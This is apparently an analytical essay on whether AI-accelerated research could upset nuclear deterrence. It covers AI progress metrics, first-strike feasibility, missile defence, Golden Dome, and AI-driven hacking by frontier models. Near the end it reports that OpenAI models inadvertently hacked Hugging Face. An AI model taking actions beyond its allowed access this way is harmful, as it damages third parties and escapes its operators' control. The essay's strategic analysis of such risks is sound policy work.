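The best evidence comes from AI research itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

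The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 was far easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

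These gains may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Models also do worse when the work calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

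Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That makes it easy to train models by trial and error. A computer can also check answers to some weapons problems, such as how to reduce the drag on a simulated wing. It takes much longer to find out whether a drone will keep working through a winter of enemy jamming.

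A second measure, pretraining loss, shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks, with a lower loss meaning better predictions. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

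Small drops in a model's loss, its error in predicting text, can bring large gains in capability. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). But this loss is far from a measure of weapons research ability. It is calculated on OpenAI's own code and, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems.

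Some direct evidence also suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal company data. It concludes that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration but has no decisive evidence for this, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

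An experiment gives a similar figure for a single engineering task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training script run faster, using either a newer Anthropic model or an older one. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a small pilot, and because it compared two models, it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

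In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that extra AI labour won't help when computing power for experiments is scarce. He still finds it plausible that this scarcity will slow progress later. Weapons researchers could reach a similar limit sooner, since many of their experiments need wind tunnels and firing ranges.

### The case for a sudden shift

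William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could soon do far more research than all human scientists combined. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the effective amount of AI labour has been growing many times faster. Growth that fast could speed up progress even if new ideas become harder to find. Rendall and colleagues quote MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion that, if developers keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely."

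Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describe what this might mean for governments. Their five problems are:

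1. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage.
2. It might change the economic and social foundations of national power.
3. It might help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction.
4. It might act on its own in ways that threaten security.
5. The pursuit of AGI might make the world less stable, whether or not anyone succeeds.

A wonder weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables a rival's ability to retaliate, would shift the balance most abruptly. Mitre and Predd think governments should prepare for one, but they also note that breakthroughs have rarely produced such weapons, with nuclear weapons an exception. More often, the advantage has gone to the country that adopted a technology well, even if another country invented it. An advantage from adopting AI well could therefore matter more than a wonder weapon, though it would probably take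 longer to develop.

### What happens when research speeds up and factories do not

Suppose a new submarine normally takes eight years to research and design, and another twelve to test, build and bring into service. If AI cuts the first stage to a tenth and halves the second, the submarine takes 0.8 + 6 = 6.8 years instead of 20. Research and design are ten times as fast, but the whole process is only about three times as fast. Even if research and design took no time, the submarine would take six years.

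The same speed-ups help some weapons much more than others. The "before" figures here are only illustrative.

| Weapon | Research and design before | Testing, production and training before | Total before | Total with AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tool | 2 years | 0.2 years | 2.2 years | 0.3 years | 7.3 times |
| Small drone | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 1.2 years | 3.3 times |
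| Submarine | 8 years | 12 years | 20 years | 6.8 years | 2.9 times |

A sudden shift is therefore most likely to come from software. It could also come from a discovery that a state can apply to equipment it already has, such as a better way to find submarines in data from existing sensors. AI could eventually make factories much faster as well by controlling robots that build more robots, but even halving production times would be a large improvement.

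Slow production also hampers the state that has to respond. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the science would reach the level otherwise expected in about 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one entered service, sensing science would be fifty years ahead of the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired. The rival would still have to build the sensors, but the United States could not quickly replace the submarines.

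### How long would a lead last?

The American lead in public models is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Cybersecurity matters more to a military balance, and in October Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in that area.

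The lead that matters to a government could be larger than this. American companies have stronger unreleased models and can run far more copies of a model than an outside user can. But Chinese developers may also have better models than the ones they publish.

Faster research alone does not turn a short lead in AI into a long lead in weapons. Suppose one country gets AI that makes research and design ten times as fast, and its rival gets the same AI six months later. Both start work on a new submarine that would take eight years to research and design without the AI. The leader finishes the design in 0.8 years. The rival does half a year's work at the old pace, then the remaining 7.5 years' worth in 0.75 years, so it finishes after 1.25 years. The leader finishes 0.45 years ahead, slightly less than its six-month lead in AI.

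If a country gets the AI *L* years before its rival, and the AI makes design work *s* times faster, the country's lead in finished designs is *L*(1 − 1/*s*) years, provided that the rival has not finished before it gets the AI. This is always less than *L*. A country with better shipyards can therefore overcome a modest disadvantage in AI. For example, if the leader finishes its submarine design less than a year ahead but takes six years to build the submarine, a rival that takes five will have it first.

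Those few months could still be valuable, because while both countries are doing research at the faster pace, the leader stays ahead by the equivalent of 4.5 years of research at the old pace. The United States has had longer technological leads without being able to disarm its rivals. For example, its first stealth attack aircraft entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter followed in 2017. But a hacking tool that is 4.5 years ahead of a rival's defences might be usable at once.

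The calculation also assumes that the speed-up stays tenfold. If AI improved itself until research was 100 times as fast before the rival got started, six months would produce about 50 years of ordinary progress. Most arguments that a small lead could become a decisive strategic advantage depend on such acceleration. The doubling at Anthropic makes this acceleration more plausible, but is still far from a hundredfold speed-up.

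Espionage could shorten a lead further. Brundage cites a 2024 RAND study that found leading AI companies were years away from being able to stop sophisticated state attackers. Someone reportedly hacked OpenAI in 2023, and US authorities arrested a man in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets from Google. A country that stole a finished model would not have to pay to train it, but would still need enough computing power to run it widely.

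A country that steals weapons research still needs the industry to use it. By 1945 Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until 1949, partly because it had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium. If AI makes designs quick to produce and easy to steal, industrial capacity may account for more of the military gap between the great powers.

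### Is speed or uncertainty the greater danger?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do. The longer it lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other, so she would prefer faster development, provided governments and companies could follow each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. She also hopes AGI could help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their actions.

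Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger. Competition leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testing of new models now takes days or weeks, while in the past companies sometimes held models back for many months. If the strategic situation can change within weeks, a government that fears losing its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to attack before it understands what is happening.

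Kreps and Brundage both appeal to the early Cold War. Kreps blames uncertainty for the repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. Brundage emphasises how long it took the superpowers to develop the ideas, contacts and agreements that made their rivalry safer. These readings are compatible, but they have different implications for AI. A faster transition would shorten the period of uncertainty but leave less time to build the hotlines and habits that helped end the earlier period.

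The disagreement is partly about dates. In 2025, Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Evidence from 2026 supports a date closer to Brundage's, at least for programming and mathematics.

Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and she recognises that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss figures, which is the kind of signal she wants. But Anthropic redacted parts of the METR assessment to avoid helping other developers, so competition is already limiting what outsiders can learn. A rival government would learn even less about military uses of the same models.

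Brundage's worry seems stronger for hacking and other software, where a state could go from discovery to use in a few months. For weapons that need factories, speeding up research would not remove the long period of uncertainty that worries Kreps. In the submarine example, the leader would finish its design in under ten months and then spend six years testing, building and training. During that time, its rivals could negotiate, try to catch up or consider attacking.

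## Could AI make a rival's nuclear forces findable and destroyable?

Faster weapons research would matter most if it let one great power destroy another's nuclear forces before the victim could use them. Strategists call this a disarming, or "splendid", first strike. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to carry out such a strike from around the mid-2030s. Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks even a superintelligence is unlikely to make such a strike reliable. Both expect sensors and weapons to improve, but they disagree about how well the other side could respond and how sure an attacker could ever be of success.

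### Five tasks at the same time

An attacker would have to do all of these within minutes of each other:

1. Strike before the rival can launch its missiles on warning of the attack.
2. Find and sink the submarines that carry nuclear missiles.
3. Find and destroy the missile launchers that move around on trucks.
4. Destroy the missiles in hardened silos.
5. Intercept whatever survives.

Even with a high chance of finding each submarine, an attacker has a much lower chance of finding them all. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea, slightly more than the United States usually has, and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Raising that to 90% would require about a 99% chance of finding each.

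A first strike meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces could fail if it missed a single submarine. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

The chances of finding each submarine may not be independent. If the attacker searches for all ten with the same satellites, a method that works against one will probably work against the others, so the chance of finding all ten could be much closer to 90%. But a single countermeasure could then hide them all.

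A rival's nuclear forces are easiest to find and destroy in peacetime. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that most of a country's bombers, mobile launchers and submarines are then at known bases, so an attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. In a crisis, when leaders are more likely to consider a first strike, the rival would send its launchers onto the roads and more submarines to sea. A surprise attack would take months to prepare, and a leak could prompt the same dispersal.

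### Striking before the rival can launch

A submarine near a rival's coast could fire a missile on a low, flat path and hit targets 2,000 km away in about ten minutes, while a land-based missile fired from the attacker's own territory would take half an hour. Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response. Striking this quickly depends less on AI than any other part of a first strike, because the missiles and submarines already exist. AI could delay the rival's response further by helping to hack its warning systems.

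Some governments have still preferred not to depend on launching before an attack lands. A 1981 American directive said the United States would not rely on launching missiles irrevocably on warning, and a White House official said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm a nuclear explosion before retaliating. Russia and China seem to be moving towards launching earlier. Russia's 2024 policy allows it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable information that a massive air or missile attack is crossing its border. A Chinese military document describes launching after China has confirmed an attack but before the warheads land.

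### Destroying the silos

Satellites can see silos, so silos depend on concrete and steel for protection. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are the best-known advocates of the view that this protection is failing. They argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons have made hardening less effective and that better remote sensing has made nuclear forces harder to conceal. AI could improve accuracy further through better guidance software.

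Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use a smaller bomb. The distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows with the cube root of its yield, so a missile that lands half as far from its target can do the same damage with an eighth of the yield. Lieber and Press argue that very accurate nuclear weapons could destroy some targets with almost no radioactive fallout. Pimpale estimates that a strike using such weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken the moral taboo against it. That estimate excludes retaliation, which could still kill millions if some of the rival's missiles survived and hit cities.

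Large numbers of silos are still a problem for an attacker. If the attacker aims two warheads at each of the 320 or so silos in China's desert fields, and each warhead has an independent 90% chance of destroying its target, the attack will destroy 99% of them on average, leaving about three. There is only a 4% chance that none will survive. The attack would use 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States now deploys on its long-range forces.

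Russia has more targets. Lieber and Press estimated in 2006 that a disarming strike on Russia would take 2,890 warheads, more than the 1,670 the United States deploys today, although better accuracy would lower the number needed.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are much harder to find than silos. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

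Submarines used to be easier to find. During the Cold War, American microphones on the seabed picked up Soviet submarines passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and American attack submarines then followed them. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled being able to tell exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Pimpale thinks the United States has since lost this ability because Russian and Chinese submarines have become quieter.

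AI might restore it by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, a process called sensor fusion. No single sensor looks sufficient:

- **Radar satellites** can sometimes detect the wake that a submarine leaves on the surface, but the wake is weaker when the submarine is deep or slow.
- **Lidar**, which uses pulses of laser light, can detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, but cannot see through cloud or sea ice.
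- **Magnetic sensors** lose range quickly because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance. China developed a detector in 2017 with a reported range of 6 km. Extending that to 60 km would take a thousandfold improvement in sensitivity.
- **Underwater drones** could follow a submarine once something else had found it. They would need a quiet source of power for long journeys, and the submarine could lead them past friendly warships.

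Pimpale suggests that an attacker could wait for clear weather before using lidar. This might work against Chinese submarines gathered in one sea, but it would not work against American submarines scattered across two oceans. Clouds cover roughly 70% of the ocean at any time. If the weather over each of ten submarines is independent, the chance that all ten are under clear sky at once is about six in a million.

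An old sighting is also of little use. By Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a submarine within 2.25 miles. An hour after a sighting, a submarine moving at 6 miles an hour could be anywhere within 6 miles of where it was seen, and it would take at least eight such weapons to cover that area. After three hours it would take at least 64. The attacker therefore has to track every submarine almost continuously, including while its own missiles are in flight.

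Countries can use cheap measures to make their submarines harder to find or destroy. Winter-Levy suggests playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon says a colleague suggested that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't reach them.

Pimpale accepts that technology may favour the submarine overall, as a 2025 review by the analyst Tom Stefanick concluded. But he thinks a country well ahead in AI could get the benefits before its rival does. He estimates that it could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years, while its rival would need at least five to seven years to field a new submarine, even with AI doing most of the design work. Until then, the rival would have to rely on decoys and new patrol patterns.

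### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on trucks, which are easier to find than submarines. Radar satellites can see through cloud and at night, and commercial ones can already detect truck-sized moving vehicles. They pass over a given area about every 30 minutes, so a launcher can hide in a shelter during each pass and drive in between. A large enough constellation would close those gaps. The United States is planning a satellite system for tracking moving vehicles, with the first launches planned for 2028.

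AI is well suited to searching the resulting images. Winter-Levy notes that intelligence agencies collect more data than their analysts can review, and that China's parades of launchers through Beijing provide pictures for training the software.

Hiding a truck-mounted launcher is also cheap. The defender can cover roads with metal mesh that blocks radar, build tunnels, or keep launchers in the radar shadow of mountains. Decoys make the attacker waste weapons. If a country has 100 launchers and 400 convincing decoys, an attacker that cannot tell them apart has to destroy all 500. In a crisis the defender could also shoot down some of the satellites, though that might start a war.

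Pimpale thinks a defender could put up the simpler covers within months. He sees this as a partial victory for the attacker, because building shelters turns a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one, though that force could still retaliate.

### The cost of stopping a missile

Stopping a missile has usually cost more than building one. In Pimpale's example, an attacker can build another missile for $1 million, and the defender needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, building more missiles would no longer be a good way to overcome missile defences.

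The example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Pimpale's longer essay puts the success rate of each of America's 44 existing long-range interceptors at 55%. If misses are independent, a defender needs six interceptors to be 99% sure of stopping a warhead. If the missile also releases ten decoys that the defender cannot tell from the warhead, the defender must shoot at all 11 objects, which takes 66 interceptors.

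| Price of an interceptor | Interceptors needed per missile | Cost of stopping a $1 million missile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | $10 million |
| $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | 6 | $600,000 |
| $100,000 | 66 | $6.6 million |

So even a hundredfold fall in price might not give the defence an advantage. The 55% rate may also be too high. Lamb and Grego (2025) write in *Golden Dome* that no American system has yet shown that it can intercept even one warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

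Interceptors in space could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases decoys. But satellites in low orbit keep circling the Earth, so only a few would be within range of any given launch. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a shield broadly similar to Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. More than 60% of that would pay for 7,800 armed satellites that together could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The satellites would need replacing about every five years because of atmospheric drag (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

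That is 780 satellites, and more than $70 billion, for each missile the space layer could engage at the same time. If AI made the whole layer ten times cheaper, it would still cost over $7 billion per missile engaged. In 2024 the Pentagon put the cost of each new Sentinel missile at about $162 million, including development and launch facilities. The comparison is rough, because the shield's cost includes 20 years of operation, but a tenfold saving would clearly not stop a rival from overwhelming the space layer with more missiles.

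After a first strike, a missile shield would face far fewer missiles. Ten missiles at once would be a tiny fraction of a full Russian attack, but might be most of what a badly damaged force could fire. Even so, one surviving Chinese Type 094 submarine carries 12 missiles, and ground-based interceptors would have to stop any that the space layer missed.

Tom Karako, a missile defence expert, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the budget office had to assume the number and type of interceptors. A different design could change these ratios considerably.

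### Could AI make weapons that cheap?

Pimpale's evidence comes mainly from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. Both categories are largely office work that AI might automate. The remaining 31–51% is the cost of providing what they sell, including materials, assembly and launch operations.

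These figures support a smaller saving than his example needs. If AI cut research and administration to a tenth of their present cost and left the rest unchanged, total costs would fall to between 38% and 56% of today's. If it made research and administration free, total costs would still be 31–51% of today's, a two- to threefold reduction. The fall from $10 million to $100,000 in his example would require savings of 99% across all costs, including manufacturing.

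Pimpale also expects suppliers' prices to fall. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the price covers research and testing, spread over a small number of units. This is a good reason to expect large savings on some components. But a country building tens of thousands of interceptors would already spread those costs over many units, leaving less for AI to save.

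He also cites a 2021 study that put aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about the same as real estate. Exposure measures how closely AI's abilities match the work people do, and is weak evidence of how far prices would fall.

The advantage would also have to last. If the rival gets similar AI within a year, its missiles and decoys become cheaper as well, and the ratio moves back towards its original level. A disarming strike would therefore require a much longer lead in AI than any country has now, or research so fast that a short lead is enough.

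### An operation that no one can rehearse

Fearon's main objection is that a disarming strike is a one-off event involving thousands of uncertain steps. Sensors, missiles, software and people would all have to work as intended on the same day, against an enemy trying to make them fail. An air traffic system is also complicated, but its operators can learn from millions of flights. However intelligent an AI is, it would have no test data for an attack that has never happened, so its estimate that the attack would succeed could be badly wrong without anyone knowing.

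A navy could test parts of the operation by secretly tracking a rival's submarines for months and sending its own submarines to check the results. This would give leaders more confidence that they could find the targets, but they still would not know how the enemy would behave after the first explosion, or whether it had hidden weapons that no sensor was set up to detect.

Fearon also argues that some things are unpredictable for any machine. If a general chooses between plans by tossing coins in a private room, an AI cannot know the choice before the order goes out. A launcher crew could pick its route the same way. The AI could still look for the launcher afterwards, so choosing a route at random does not by itself protect the launcher from surveillance.

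Edward Geist makes a stronger claim about surveillance in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises it, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers. Sensor fusion requires working out which reports from different sensors refer to the same object. Even with only two sensors and 20 objects, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair the reports.

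A computer doesn't have to check every pairing. Fast methods exist for two sensors, and good approximations often work for three or more, although the general problem is then far harder. An approximation might be good enough to find most submarines but is much less adequate for finding all of them, and the defender can add as many decoys as it can afford. Geist therefore makes a stronger case that AI can't guarantee finding every submarine than that it can't improve tracking.

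Even a strike that destroyed all of a state's missiles might not prevent nuclear retaliation, since there are other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small weapons into its rival's territory, hide them on the seabed, or send them into ports on underwater drones. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Such weapons would help preserve a state's ability to retaliate, but a country that found a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its cities might well go to war.

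Winter-Levy and Lalwani think politics would also hold leaders back. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system knows the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president might not believe it, and might not attack even if he did. A strike that destroyed 95% of China's 620 warheads would leave about 31.

These arguments make a deliberate attack in peacetime look very unlikely. They are weaker in a crisis, when a leader may think that nuclear war is coming anyway and want only to reduce the damage. If a first strike and missile defences together would cut that damage to a tenth, then by the earlier crisis-stability calculation, striking first would look better once the chance of an enemy attack passed 10%. Damage would probably not fall in proportion to the number of warheads, because the first few dozen would hit the largest cities. But a capability that is far too unreliable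 for a planned attack can still be tempting in an emergency. Fearon also thinks mutual fear in a crisis is the more likely danger.

### When countermeasures come too late

Winter-Levy considers the relative speed of the two sides critical. If one country's AI improves faster than another can protect its forces, the second country's weapons may be exposed during a "window of vulnerability."

A rival gets the most warning from the parts of a disarming capability it can see, such as satellites and a missile shield under construction. It might not notice that software had become much better at finding submarines in data its enemy already collects. Pimpale also discusses disguising the hardware, for example by adapting a commercial satellite network such as Starlink to work as radar too. A secret advantage is more useful for a surprise attack, but a state cannot openly threaten a rival with it,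 and the rival may assume it exists anyway.

Governments can prepare for this without knowing whose forecast is right, by buying decoys and improving communications with submarines before they need them. Lieber and Press instead recommend that the United States improve its own counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. If it did, Russia and China would have more reason to think that they were the ones facing a window of vulnerability.

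### Why a false belief can be dangerous

A state could attack because it fears that a rival is close to a disarming capability, even if that capability is a fantasy, as the political scientist Karl Mueller notes in the Kreps and colleagues volume.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how a country can react when it believes its nuclear forces are vulnerable, even if the belief is mistaken. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy US bombers on the ground. The United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, sped up work on its Minuteman missiles and built radars that made it possible to launch before Soviet missiles landed. President Eisenhower also gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. In 1961, satellite photographs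 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

Each of these measures makes sense for a state that thinks its arsenal is vulnerable, and each can make war more likely. Building more missiles gives the rival a reason to do the same. Delegating launch authority lets more people decide to use nuclear weapons. Bombers kept in the air can crash, as two did in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium.

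Launch on warning leaves little time to discover a mistake. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, once heard by phone in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. A minute before he planned to telephone the president, he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system registered sunlight reflected off clouds as American missiles.

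### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, is the current test of how rivals react to a shield that may never work. President Trump's January 2025 order called for a defence against missile attacks from any enemy, including Russia and China. But General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would first give priority to stopping attacks by smaller "rogue" states and surprise attacks on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A first stage, due in 2028, would mostly connect existing systems, and a second, due in 2035, would add new technology.

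Much of Golden Dome is still at an early stage. Twelve contractors passed ground tests for space-based interceptors in summer 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The first large tests of the wider system focused on command-and-control software, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

Golden Dome's funding is less secure than its schedule suggests. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the programme has committed all of it (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). For 2027, the Pentagon requested most of the money through a special budget bill that may not pass. Senate appropriators objected and proposed about $9.8 billion in the regular budget instead. They also want an independent cost estimate, because Guetlein's figure of $185 billion is so far below the budget office's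 $1.2 trillion. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) reports doubts that a project so closely associated with Trump will survive a change of president.

Russia and China have objected from the start, calling the plan deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that both will respond to what the shield might become as well as what it can do now. In 2018, for example, Putin presented a set of new nuclear delivery systems as a response to America's withdrawal from the treaty that had limited missile defences. With New START gone, Russia could also quickly add warheads to its existing missiles.

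It is harder to say how much of China's build-up is a response to Golden Dome. China started its new silo fields years before Trump announced the shield, though fear of earlier American missile defences may have contributed to the decision to build them. China tested a submarine-launched intercontinental missile in July 2026, and its disarmament ambassador defended the country's military modernisation as legitimate, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026).

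The budget office does not expect even the $1.2 trillion system to stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, the office considers the strategic consequences unclear because they depend on how capable an adversary thinks the system is. Russian and Chinese planners will have to act before anyone knows whether the second stage of Golden Dome works, because work on a submarine they want at sea in 2035 has to be under way by about 2030.

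## Could AI-run hacking and codebreaking blind or disarm a great power?

A state could disarm a rival without destroying its missiles if hackers blinded the rival's early-warning system or stopped launch orders from getting through. The rival's submarines and silos would survive but might never fire. Codebreaking is a less visible threat, because a state can benefit from reading a rival's messages for years without damaging anything. AI became much better at both hacking and codebreaking in 2026. They affect the risk of war differently, largely because a state has to choose when to carry out a damaging hack but can read messages continuously.

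### How a hack produces a military effect

Hackers need access to the right network, which can take months or years of spying. They must keep that access through software updates and security checks until they need it. The disruption has to come at the right time and last long enough for other forces to use it. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) recounts how Israel reportedly used a cyber operation to disable Syrian air defences during its 2007 raid on the al Kibar reactor. The defences had to fail only briefly, because aircraft destroyed the reactor.

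The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that cyber operations usually do little damage by themselves, and that victims can often repair it once they discover the intrusion. Hackers also have to tailor almost every operation to its target. He therefore thinks hacking matters in war mainly when it supports other forces.

A state can easily lose its access to an enemy's networks. The enemy may discover the intrusion and cut off that access, or a technician may do so unknowingly by installing a routine update. So while a state can parade its missiles to deter an enemy, it has to hide its network access, just as Japan in 1904 had to hide how it planned to beat Russia. Lindsay calls this the "cyber commitment problem", but it differs from a rising state's inability to make binding promises.

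This secrecy also rules out a treaty that counts such capabilities. New START could limit missiles and bombers because each side could count the other's, but a state that declared its hidden access to a rival's systems would lose that access. Lindsay thinks cyber arms control proposals are not credible because they ask states to promise honesty about an activity that depends on deception.

AI could help an attacker greatly by quickly replacing lost access to a defender's systems. Suppose an attacker needs access to six separate systems at once, and keeps each one for 20 months on average. If replacing a lost access takes six months, each system is available about 77% of the time, but all six are available at once only 21% of the time. If AI cut the replacement time to a week, all six would be available 93% of the time, and the attacker could strike almost whenever it liked. This assumes that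 the systems are independent and that the attacker notices each loss at once, which a defender could prevent by leaving the intruder connected and feeding it false information.

### What frontier models could do in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it only to selected companies for defensive work. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* that the model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, some of them decades old. Within 24 hours it found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw that gave an outsider complete control of a machine running FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to search for flaws overnight and had working attacks the next morning.

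According to Krishnan, Mythos turns known flaws into working attacks 72.4% of the time. Anthropic measured this on flaws in one part of the Firefox browser, without some of the browser's usual protections, so the figure does not measure how often the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a test closer to a real operation. It asked Mythos Preview to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to finish the task, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Unlike a military network, the simulated network had no defenders trying to find and remove the intruder.

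Later models are more capable. In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest abilities at first. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserved that label for models that could, for example, attack many well-protected critical systems without human help.

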